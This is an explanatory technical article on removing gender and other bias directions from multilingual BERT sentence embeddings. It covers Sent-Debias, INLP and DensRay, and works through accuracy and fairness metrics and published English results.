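# Sentence-Level Debiasing of Multilingual Language Models and Its Failures in Non-English Classification

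## What is a bias direction in a multilingual language model?

Sentence-level debiasing is a way to make text classifiers depend less on sensitive attributes, which are personal characteristics such as gender, race, age or country that should not affect a decision. It changes the output of a language model called an encoder and leaves the training text as it is. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which a classifier then uses to decide, for example, whether a tweet is hate speech. If gender shows up in these vectors mainly as movement along one line, that line is the bias direction, and debiasing measures how far each sentence lies along it and subtracts that amount. When one line is not enough, a set of perpendicular lines makes up a bias subspace.

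Much of this work began in English. The best-known method, Sent-Debias, published in 2020, finds a bias direction by comparing sentences that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". On a multilingual encoder, it left hate speech detection intact in English but ruined much of it in Italian, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese, even though some bias scores improved. Understanding how both happened requires knowing what the vector contains and how researchers score a classifier.

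### From a sentence to a vector

BERT, the encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. In the base-size model, each vector has 768 numbers, and twelve successive layers revise the vectors. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides of it. The final layer outputs one vector per token, and together these vectors are called the last hidden state.

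A classifier needs one vector for the whole sentence. BERT puts a special token, CLS (short for "classification"), in front of every input, and the CLS vector in the last hidden state can represent the full text. The other common choice is to average the vectors of the ordinary tokens. Either result is a sentence embedding, but the two are not interchangeable. During pretraining, BERT learns to predict masked words and whether one passage follows another. It uses the CLS vector for the second task, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

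The classifier on top of the encoder has one row of 768 weights per class. It multiplies the sentence embedding by each row and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Studies differ in how much of the system they train. Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier's weights and all 110 million parameters of the encoder. It takes less computation to freeze the encoder, compute each embedding once and train only the classifier. Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on finding names in English news text. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 out of 100, against 96.1 for frozen vectors from the top four layers and 94.9 for those from the last layer alone, though the classifier they trained on the frozen vectors was a small neural network rather than a single linear layer.

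The choice matters more for debiasing than those scores suggest, because fine-tuning moves the embeddings. A gender direction measured on the pretrained encoder may not be the direction along which gender varies after fine-tuning. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li et al., 2020), which introduced Sent-Debias, therefore reports results both for the pretrained encoder and for encoders fine-tuned on a task first. The multilingual studies differ on this point. *Model and Evaluation* (Lin, He et al., 2023) puts its classifier on the CLS vector and fine-tunes the encoder, while *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser et al., 2025) trains classifiers on vectors taken from the last layer.

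### Many languages in one space

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has the same design but was pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, which share one vocabulary of about 110,000 word pieces, according to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* page. (The uncased version, which Lin and colleagues used, covers 102.) Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) note in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that the model receives no marker of the input language and that nothing in its training explicitly encourages similar representations for a sentence and its translation.

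Sentences and their translations still have related vectors. Pires and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each sentence in 5,000 English-German translation pairs, then computed the average difference between the English and German vectors. They added this difference to each English vector and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the bottom layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time. A single shift therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two languages. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers, perhaps because predicting a masked word requires information about its language. Classifiers usually use these last layers.

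*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) hypothesizes that a sentence embedding is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that represents the meaning. If the first part is nearly the same for every sentence in a language, one can estimate it as that language's average embedding and subtract it. Even if the hypothesis is right, it only explains where each language's embeddings are located, and the direction from "he" to "she" could still differ between languages.

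mBERT also does not represent all its languages equally well. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, tested it on finding names in 99 languages. Performance dropped sharply for the 30% of languages with the least Wikipedia text, and for the very smallest it was more than ten points behind an older method, even though training had oversampled small languages to compensate. The cause was too little text rather than sharing a model with a hundred other languages, since encoders that Wu and Dredze trained on single small languages did even worse.

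Italian, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese have large Wikipedias by mBERT's standards, so this explanation does not fit the trouble in those languages well. In Wu and Dredze's count, the English Wikipedia file is 15.5 gigabytes and the Yoruba one about 10 megabytes. Spanish falls between 2.8 and 5.7 gigabytes and the other three between 1.4 and 2.8, so all four are among the eleven largest of the 99 languages counted. In Wu and Dredze's regression, the amount of labelled data for the task predicted performance better than Wikipedia size did.

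### The direction and the subtraction

The sentences "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" differ in one word, so the difference between their embeddings should mainly reflect gender. But Sent-Debias pools many pairs, because the difference from a single pair also reflects incidental features of the wording. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that the same bias subspace applies to all sentences, regardless of topic.

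In Spanish, changing "él es médico" to "ella es médica" changes the noun as well as the pronoun. Many Spanish nouns also have a grammatical gender unrelated to people. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) gives the example of *agua*, "water", which is feminine. A bias direction estimated in such a language may therefore mix people's gender with grammatical gender.

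Once there is a direction, removing it takes one line of algebra. Write h for a sentence embedding and v₁, v₂ and so on for the bias directions, each of length one and all perpendicular to one another. The debiased embedding is

h′ = h − Σ⟨h, vᵢ⟩vᵢ

where ⟨h, vᵢ⟩ is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. It measures how far h extends along vᵢ. The operation as a whole is the projection.

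Suppose embeddings had three dimensions instead of 768, with "he is a doctor" at (4, 5, 2) and "she is a doctor" at (1, 1, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the direction of length one is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The "he" embedding extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along v, and subtracting 6.4 × v leaves (0.16, −0.12, 2). The "she" embedding extends 1.4 along v, and subtracting 1.4 × v leaves the same vector. The two embeddings are now identical, so a classifier that uses only these embeddings can't treat the sentences differently.

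The projection also changes sentences that have no gender in them. Let "the train was late" be (2, 1, 3). It extends 2 along v, and it becomes (0.8, −0.6, 3). Whether this does harm depends on what the classifier was using. For a linear classifier with weights w and one bias direction, the new score is

⟨w, h′⟩ = ⟨w, h⟩ − ⟨h, v⟩⟨w, v⟩

If w is perpendicular to v, the last term is zero and the score doesn't change. With w = (0, 1, 1), the train sentence's score falls from 4 to 2.4. If w points along v, every sentence scores zero and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Retraining after the projection helps only to the extent that the remaining dimensions carry the same information. The damage is therefore hard to judge from the number of directions removed, even when it is only one out of 768.

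### Scoring a classifier for accuracy and for fairness

Suppose a moderation classifier has gone through 200 tweets, half by men and half by women, with 20 hateful tweets in each half.

| Authors | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |
| Women | 10 | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| All | 26 | 14 | 12 | 148 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here (26 + 148) / 200, or 87%. The true positive rate is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags, here 26 of 40, or 65%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless tweets that it flags, here 12 of 160, or 7.5%.

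The F-score of a class is the harmonic mean of the share of items assigned to the class that belong there and the share of its real members that the classifier found. For hateful tweets these shares are 26/38 and 26/40, which gives an F-score of 0.67. For harmless tweets the F-score is 0.92. Macro-F is the plain average of the two F-scores, 0.79, so the rare class counts as much as the common one.

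AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful tweet higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Calculating it normally requires the underlying scores. If the classifier outputs only yes or no, and ties count as half, the AUC calculated from the table is 0.79.

Fairness measures compare the rows. The classifier flags 80% of the hateful tweets by men and 50% of those by women, so the true positive rate (TPR) gap is 30 percentage points. Lin and colleagues instead use the monolingual equality difference (MED), which adds up how far each group's false positive rate lies from the overall rate within a language. Here the rates are 10% for men and 5% for women against 7.5% overall, so MED is 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05. The TPR gap depends on which hateful tweets the classifier misses, while MED depends on which harmless tweets it flags, so one can improve while the other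 gets worse.

A classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect TPR gap and a perfect MED, because its true and false positive rates are zero for everyone. Its accuracy on these tweets is still 80%, so the failure is visible only in its macro-F of 0.44 and AUC of 0.5.

A low bias score means little unless the classifier still works. Published results show this problem even without debiasing. In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) trained several classifiers on Polish tweets, of which 8.9% were hateful. The mBERT classifier reached 82.4% accuracy, but its macro-F was 0.478 and its AUC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. It still looked far fairer on age than plain logistic regression, with group differences in false positives and false negatives that summed to 0.054, against 0.315, though the logistic regression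 worked much better, with an AUC of 0.804.

A moderation system with the figures above would take down men's harmless posts twice as often as women's and leave up a larger share of women's hateful posts than of men's. Similar gaps can affect hiring. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from online biographies. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has. They also simulated repeated rounds in which the people correctly identified became the next candidates, and the imbalance grew from round to round.

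### Bias in the model and bias in the task

The TPR gap and MED measure bias in a finished classifier's decisions on a task. An intrinsic bias score is computed from the language model itself and needs no task. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes the main kinds. One kind compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. For each gendered word, it takes the average similarity to a set of career words and subtracts the average similarity to a set of family words. The score is the difference between the male and female averages of these results, divided by the standard deviation, and zero means no measured association. Another kind masks a word in a sentence such as "___ is an engineer" and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "he" and "she".

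Some studies use both intrinsic and task-based measures. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) pairs a pronoun-ranking test on the model with the TPR gap on biographies. Neither kind of measure can replace the other, since a survey by Ramesh and colleagues reports a lack of correlation between intrinsic scores and bias in tasks. Even if a debiasing method brings an intrinsic score close to zero, classifiers may not treat people more equally.

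### The person mentioned and the person writing

"Gender bias" can also refer to the gender of different people. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) distinguishes the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. In the biographies, the relevant gender is that of the person described, and English pronouns mark it explicitly. In the hate speech corpus of Huang and colleagues, it is that of the person who wrote the tweet. They inferred it from the profile photo and ignored the text so that the group labels would be independent of the classifier's input.

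The author's identity matters in hate speech classification, and pronouns cannot capture it. Huang and colleagues note that whether a racial slur is hate speech depends in part on who is using it. But a woman's tweet about a football match may contain no gendered word, and English has no pronoun for a young author or an American one. The wording of a tweet does carry some information about its author. On the English tweets, simple classifiers predicted age, gender, race and country better than chance, and did so best from the choice of words. But the direction that separates "he" sentences from "she" sentences may be very different from whatever separates men's tweets from women's.

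## How does Sent-Debias work, and what did it achieve in English?

### The word-level method behind it

Sent-Debias adapts a method designed for single words. Before encoders such as BERT, programs usually represented text with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined embeddings trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". They generated 150 analogies of this kind from "she" and "he" and had ten crowd workers rate each one. For 29 of them, at least five of the ten workers saw a gender stereotype.

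They found the gender direction using ten word pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". One pair is not enough because words can have unrelated uses. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. The differences between the paired words' vectors did not all point the same way, but a single direction accounted for most of their variation, a far larger share than a single direction does for ten random vectors.

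The method then makes two changes. "Neutralize" subtracts the component along the gender direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and leaves gendered words such as "mother" unchanged. "Equalize" adjusts the two words in a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both are equally far from every neutral word, such as "babysit". Someone has to decide which words are neutral and which form pairs.

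Sent-Debias also assumes that gender bias lies along straight lines in the embedding space. *Exploring the Linear Subspace* (2020) calls this assumption critical and unstated, since nothing guarantees that a complex social phenomenon has such a simple shape.

The word-level method doesn't carry over directly to sentences. It edits the entries of a finite dictionary, but the number of possible sentences is unlimited. BERT also computes a new vector each time a word appears, so there is no fixed entry to correct. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) point out in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* that the same word can show bias in one context and none in another, and that it isn't obvious which of an encoder's millions of parameters are responsible.

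One workaround is to debias the word vectors and average them into a sentence embedding. When Liang and colleagues tried this with BERT, their main bias score rose from 0.354 for the unmodified encoder to 0.861, where zero means no measured bias. Retraining the encoder on balanced text would take too much computation to repeat for every newly discovered bias. Sent-Debias instead edits the encoder's sentence embeddings without changing the encoder.

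### From word pairs to a projection

Sent-Debias has four steps and starts from a list of words that differ only in the sensitive attribute. For gender, Liang and colleagues used the same ten pairs as Bolukbasi and colleagues. For religion, they used six triplets, such as "synagogue", "church" and "mosque".

The second step puts these words into sentences. The easy way is to fill in templates such as "This is a ___", but Liang and colleagues expected a direction estimated from varied, natural text to work better. They searched five collections for sentences that contained a listed word:

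- the first tenth of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles
- film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank
- Reddit discussions of politics, electronics and relationships
- dialogue from the television series *Friends*
- spoken video reviews by about a thousand people

Sent-Debias copies each sentence and replaces a word with its counterpart, so "his fans" in a film review becomes "her fans" in the copy. The 13,750 sentences from Wikipedia average 24 words, and those from *Friends* dialogue average 8.

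Swapping single words produces errors even in English. The list pairs "his" with "her" but has no entry for "him", so a literal swap turns "they saw her" into "they saw his". Such errors would be far more common in a language where adjectives and nouns also change with gender.

In the third step, the encoder turns all these sentences into embeddings, and principal component analysis (PCA) is used to estimate the bias subspace. The first principal component is the direction in which the embeddings are most spread out. The second is the direction perpendicular to the first with the most spread, and so on. The user keeps the first k components as the bias subspace. In practice k is usually one, according to Pérez-Peralta and colleagues.

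The last step, projection, corresponds to "neutralize" in the word-level method. Liang and colleagues dropped "equalize" because it needs a list of matching pairs, and nobody can list every sentence that contains "man" or "woman". They argue that dropping it does no harm, since the projected embeddings are perpendicular to the bias subspace with or without equalizing and so contain no bias by their definition.

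Liang and colleagues also had no way to list all the neutral sentences, so they applied the projection to every sentence in their classification tasks. Sent-Debias therefore removes the gender component even from "she gave birth to me", whereas the word-level method leaves the gender component of "mother" intact. They acknowledge this limitation and warn that it could lower accuracy on data with many such sentences.

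### Which average to subtract before PCA

PCA has no information about gender. It finds whatever varies most, so the result depends on what one subtracts from the embeddings beforehand. The formula that Liang and colleagues print is

V = PCAₖ( ⋃ⱼ { w − μⱼ : w ∈ Rⱼ } )

Here R₁ is the set of embeddings of all the male sentences, R₂ is the set for their female counterparts, μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two sets, and V is the bias subspace. The method subtracts μ₁ from each male embedding and μ₂ from each female embedding. But this removes the gap between the averages, which is the most obvious sign of gender in the data, before PCA begins.

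That gap can carry a lot of information about gender. In *Bounded Degradation in Latent Representation Under Bias Subspace Removal*, Amin, Nemeth and Jesser subtracted one group's average embedding from another's in a set of job biographies, and found that this single vector can correlate with gender above 0.95. Some of that correlation may reflect occupation, since the men and women in the biographies hold different jobs. Matched sentence pairs have identical topics, so the gap between them should reflect gender more cleanly.

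The alternative is to subtract each pair's own average. Four invented two-dimensional embeddings show the difference. The first number represents gender and the second represents topic.

| Sentence | Embedding | Minus class average | Minus pair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a doctor | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| She is a doctor | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| He is at the beach | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, 0) |
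| She is at the beach | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (−1, 0) |

The male average is (1, 0) and the female average is (−1, 0). After subtracting each group's average from its own embeddings, the points differ only in topic, so PCA returns the topic direction, (0, 1). Projecting that direction out of the original embeddings leaves (1, 0) for both "he" sentences and (−1, 0) for both "she" sentences. A classifier could still separate the "he" sentences from the "she" sentences perfectly, but it could no longer distinguish the doctor sentences from the beach sentences.

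The pair averages are (0, 3) and (0, −3). Subtracting each average from the sentences in its pair removes the topic, and PCA then returns the gender direction, (1, 0). After the projection, both doctor sentences are at (0, 3) and both beach sentences are at (0, −3), as intended.

Real embeddings are less tidy, but the same thing happens in general. Write cᵢ for the midpoint of pair i and dᵢ for the male embedding minus the female one. The two embeddings are then cᵢ + dᵢ/2 and cᵢ − dᵢ/2. PCA works from the covariance matrix, which records how far the points spread in each direction. With class averages subtracted, the matrix is

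Cov(c) + ¼ Cov(d)

and with pair averages subtracted, it is

¼ Cov(d) + ¼ d̄ d̄ᵀ

where d̄ is the average difference between male and female embeddings. The first matrix contains all the variation in topic, length and style, Cov(c), and nothing of d̄. Some trace of gender survives in Cov(d) if the difference is larger in some sentences than in others, but variation between topics will probably swamp it. The second matrix keeps d̄ and drops Cov(c).

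The word-level algorithm of Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracts the average of each pair, but one passage in their paper instead describes running PCA on the ten difference vectors. Standard PCA software first subtracts the average of its inputs, which would delete d̄ again. In the table above, both differences are (2, 0), so nothing would remain. In a code comment, the developers of Responsibly, a Python package that reimplements the method, call this description a mistake. They follow the original code and subtract the midpoint of each pair. WEFE, another package, also subtracts the midpoint.

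It is less clear what people who run Sent-Debias compute. The README for *sent debias*, the code that Liang, Li and colleagues released, gives commands for training and testing but doesn't describe the centring. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) re-evaluated the method with that code in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* and mention only PCA on the sentence embeddings. The README for their own code lists a separate script for the subspace but doesn't mention the centring. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues don't specify it either. Their version also appears to skip the natural sentences, since it takes a list of word pairs and no text collection.

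The published results are only weak evidence. When Meade and colleagues removed the gender direction from BERT, its ability to predict masked words barely changed, while one measure of gender bias fell by almost a third. These BERT results would be surprising if the projection had removed the main direction of topic variation, so they favour pair averages. On GPT-2, which predicts the next word, the same procedure made predictions much worse and more than doubled that bias measure, although two other measures improved.

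Anyone who implements Sent-Debias from the printed formula alone could therefore remove useful information and leave most of the gender information in place. If the method fails, we need to know which centring was used before we can draw any conclusions about the idea behind it.

### What changed in the bias scores

Liang and colleagues measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), an intrinsic bias score that applies the cosine comparison of word sets to whole sentences. SEAT puts each word into a simple template such as "This is a ___" and compares the embeddings of the resulting sentences. It produces an effect size whose sign shows the direction of the association.

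They ran six gender tests, which compare male and female names or terms on three contrasts. These are the results for pretrained BERT:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names, career or family | 0.477 | −0.096 |
| Terms, career or family | 0.108 | −0.437 |
| Terms, mathematics or arts | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Names, mathematics or arts | 0.254 | 0.194 |
| Terms, science or arts | 0.399 | −0.075 |
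| Names, science or arts | 0.636 | 0.540 |

The average absolute effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.256. Effect sizes moved closer to zero on five tests, though only slightly on two of them, and the association between gendered terms and career reversed direction and became four times as strong. An effect size can grow after a projection partly because it is a difference divided by a standard deviation. If the projection makes all the associations smaller, the standard deviation shrinks too, and a small remaining difference can produce a large effect size.

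The results were less consistent after fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three English tasks, which involve deciding whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a passage answers a question (QNLI). They estimated a new bias subspace for each fine-tuned encoder. They also tested ELMo, an older encoder that they did not fine-tune. The averages below are calculated from their individual scores.

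| Encoder | Tests closer to zero | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretrained | 5 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 3 of 6 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA | 2 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI | 4 of 6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| ELMo | 4 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Across all five encoders, 18 of the 30 scores moved closer to zero, but the CoLA encoder looked more biased on average after debiasing than before. The improvement on SST-2 came mostly from one test, which went from 1.153 to −0.755. One QNLI score moved away from zero, from −0.087 to 0.716. The largest overall improvement was on the pretrained encoder, which people normally fine-tune before using it as a classifier.

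For religion, they used a different score, which runs from 0 to 2 and is best at 1. It improved from 0.035 to 0.379 on pretrained BERT, from 1.200 to 1.000 after fine-tuning on SST-2, and from 0.243 to 0.757 after fine-tuning on CoLA.

Sent-Debias reduced bias slightly more with natural sentences than with simple templates. Using templates instead of the five text collections lowered the average gender effect size on pretrained BERT from 0.354 to 0.298, which was most of the reduction achieved with natural sentences. On the SST-2 encoder, bias scores fell as the number of Wikipedia sentences grew, while on the QNLI encoder the benefit soon levelled off. Drawing a fixed total of 1,080 sentences from more kinds of text also lowered the scores.

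SEAT scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Three studies tested the uncased base model of BERT without debiasing. On names and career, Liang and colleagues measured 0.477, Meade and colleagues 0.931, and Kaneko and Bollegala 1.04. On terms and mathematics, they measured 0.253, −0.124 and 0.18 respectively, so the results differ even in the direction of the bias. One likely reason is that the studies used different sentence embeddings. Liang and colleagues took BERT's "pooled output", which is the CLS vector after one more trained layer, while Meade and colleagues averaged the token vectors of the last hidden state. Liang and colleagues' 2020 paper is also internally inconsistent, because its text gives the score for terms and mathematics before fine-tuning as 0.542, more than twice the figure in its table.

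Liang and colleagues caution that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that an encoder has none, because it tests only the associations on its word lists. An encoder might score zero on the career and mathematics tests and still associate gender with other things.

### What happened to accuracy

The projection lowered BERT's performance on all three tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 92.7 | 89.1 |
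| CoLA, grammaticality | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| QNLI, questions and answers | 91.3 | 90.6 |

Liang and colleagues describe the decreases on SST-2 and CoLA as small, between 1 and 3%, and conclude that debiasing does not hurt performance. This understates the drop on SST-2, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points and the share of misclassified reviews rose by about half, from 7.3% to 10.9%. ELMo lost two points on CoLA but gained 0.4 on SST-2.

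They suggest a different cause for each task. Judging grammar depends on details such as whether a pronoun fits the rest of the sentence, and removing gender information may obscure them. In sentiment data, the labels correlate with gender, so removing gender information also removes a clue that helped the classifier's score. In that case, part of the drop would be a desired effect of debiasing, but they did not measure how much.

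Liang and colleagues write that they trained a linear classifier on top of the debiased embeddings, but the training command with debiasing in their code's README also turns on an option to tune BERT itself. If BERT is tuned while the projection is in place, training can move useful information out of the removed direction, and the loss of accuracy will be smaller than if BERT were frozen.

Liang and colleagues also had to re-estimate the bias subspace each time they fine-tuned BERT, which means running thousands of paired sentences through every new encoder. They left open whether a debiasing method could remain effective after fine-tuning or update its subspace with little computation.

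All of this work, including the word lists and tasks, was in English. The Sent-Debias paper acknowledges that bias can take other forms in other languages, particularly those with grammatical gender, and calls for extending the method to them.

### The English re-evaluation

Meade and colleagues later compared five debiasing methods, including Sent-Debias, on four English models: BERT, its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-2. They replaced the five text collections with a 2.5% sample of English Wikipedia and used a longer list of gendered word pairs.

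Besides SEAT, they used two other intrinsic tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both pair a stereotypical version of a sentence with an anti-stereotypical one, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical version a higher probability. A score of 50 means no overall preference. They measured accuracy with GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that includes SST-2, CoLA and QNLI. The table gives the scores before and after Sent-Debias for gender.

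| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 → 0.434 | 60.28 → 59.37 | 57.25 → 52.29 | 77.74 → 77.81 |
| ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.352 | 59.93 → 58.38 | 48.09 → 47.33 | 79.10 → 78.46 |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 → 0.846 | 66.32 → 62.77 | 60.15 → 52.11 | 81.28 → 81.40 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.251 | 62.65 → 56.05 | 56.87 → 56.11 | 73.01 → 72.63 |

On BERT, all three bias scores improved, though StereoSet changed by less than one point. INLP, which repeatedly trains a gender classifier and removes the direction it uses, lowered BERT's SEAT score further, to 0.204. Sent-Debias again worsened the result on the test of gendered terms and career, moving it past zero from 0.090 to −0.298. Liang and colleagues had found the same overshoot with a different sentence embedding and different text, so it is unlikely to be chance.

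GPT-2's results are harder to interpret. Its SEAT score more than doubled, but the original model had shown no statistically significant bias on any of the six tests, which led Meade and colleagues to doubt the test. Its StereoSet score improved more than any other model's, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 30.2 to 65.5. A model that chose at random between the two versions of each sentence would score a perfect 50 on StereoSet, so a debiased model may look fairer because it has become a worse language model. BERT's equivalent measure barely changed, from 4.47 to 4.48, which makes its smaller improvements more credible.

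Sent-Debias did little to reduce racial bias in BERT. The model's SEAT score for race went from 0.620 to 0.612, and its StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores both got slightly worse. For religion, SEAT and StereoSet improved a little and CrowS-Pairs got worse. The religion part of CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples, and Meade and colleagues warn against reading much into such scores. Still, even in English there was little evidence that Sent-Debias works for attributes other than gender.

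Accuracy results were better than in 2020. After debiasing, BERT's score on SST-2 fell from 92.6 to 92.3, while its scores on CoLA and QNLI rose slightly. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the models after debiasing them, which they suggest lets a model relearn any task-relevant information the projection removed.

If so, the model might relearn gender associations too. Meade and colleagues measured bias in the debiased models before fine-tuning and accuracy afterwards, so they did not show that any one classifier was both fair and accurate. They also did not test whether debiasing reduced unequal treatment in an application. They studied only English and noted that many of the methods cannot reduce gender bias in languages with grammatical gender, such as French.

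## How do other methods choose which directions to erase?

Sent-Debias estimates its direction from word pairs such as "he" and "she". Many other methods start from examples labelled with the sensitive attribute, such as biographies with their subject's gender or tweets with their author's age. These methods can handle attributes with no obvious word pairs, but someone has to collect the labels. The direction they find can also differ from the one found with word pairs.

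### Word pairs and labelled texts can disagree

This example uses four invented tweets with two-dimensional embeddings. The first number in each embedding depends on whether the tweet is about a man or a woman, and the second depends mostly on the author's style.

| Tweet | Embedding | Word-list direction erased | Label direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a man, about a man | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
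| By a man, about a woman | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| By a woman, about a man | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| By a woman, about a woman | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (−1, 0) |

Replacing "he" with "she" changes only the first number, so the word-list direction is (1, 0). The men's tweets average (0, 2) and the women's average (0, −2), so the direction between the two labelled groups is (0, 1).

After erasing the word-list direction, a classifier can still infer the author's gender every time from the sign of the second number. Erasing the label direction instead leaves tweets by men and women at the same two points, but a classifier could still use the first number to tell whom a tweet is about and treat tweets about women differently. The right choice depends on whose gender matters for the decision.

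Labels can help even when both approaches target the same kind of gender information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) labelled 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female, based on where each word's embedding lay along the line between "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 80.7% when they removed ten directions taken from the word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and to 54.4% when they instead removed ten directions learned from the labels. The labels themselves came from the "he"–"she" line, so the advantage came from fitting the directions to thousands of words rather than from extra human knowledge about gender.

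### INLP: train a classifier, erase its direction, repeat

Ravfogel and colleagues learned those directions with INLP, which first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings. For a binary attribute, the classifier has one row of weights, which INLP uses as the bias direction in the usual projection. A new classifier may still be able to predict the attribute from the remaining dimensions, so INLP trains one on the projected embeddings and removes its direction too. This repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so each round removes one more dimension.

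INLP can erase more than it needs to, as it does with the four tweets. The linear classifier that leaves the widest margin between men's and women's tweets has weights (−1, 1). Erasing that direction moves the men's tweets to (2, 2) and (0, 0) and the women's to (0, 0) and (−2, −2). A new classifier can still get three of the four right, so INLP also erases (1, 1). This moves all four tweets to (0, 0) and leaves no information for any task, although erasing (0, 1) alone would have hidden the author's gender.

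Real embeddings have more dimensions, but INLP can remove many of them. For biographies encoded with BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 gender classifiers in sequence, enough to remove 300 of the 768 dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) ran 20 rounds of INLP to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's token vectors. This removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

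In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only one direction, the difference between the average embeddings of the two gender groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less. However, INLP did better on an intrinsic test of word associations.

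### DensRay and SAL: compare the groups directly

DensRay finds its direction with a formula instead of repeated training. Dufter and Schütze designed it for word embeddings in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019), and Liang, Dufter and Schütze adapted it to BERT and mBERT in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (2020). DensRay needs male and female words, but they don't have to be paired. For the base-size BERT, Liang et al. collected 5,000 occurrences of 46 gendered words from Wikipedia and recorded the token vector of each occurrence at every layer. They then calculated one direction per layer and subtracted it from all token vectors before passing them to the next layer.

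At each layer, DensRay chooses the direction q of length one that maximises

Σ_different ⟨q, eᵢ − eⱼ⟩² − Σ_same ⟨q, eᵢ − eⱼ⟩²

where eᵢ and eⱼ are token vectors. The first sum covers pairs of different genders, and the second covers pairs of the same gender. (The explanation in the 2020 paper swaps the two, but its formula is correct.) The solution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from these differences.

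Liang, Dufter and Schütze used equal numbers of male and female examples and weighted both sums equally, so the variation within each group appears in both sums and cancels out. The remainder is proportional to ⟨q, δ⟩², where δ is the male average minus the female average. DensRay's direction is therefore δ scaled to length one. Unlike DensRay, PCA doesn't use the gender labels.

Because of the cancellation, the formula also yields only one gender direction. This may explain why Liang, Dufter and Schütze found that removing more directions harmed the model without reducing bias further.

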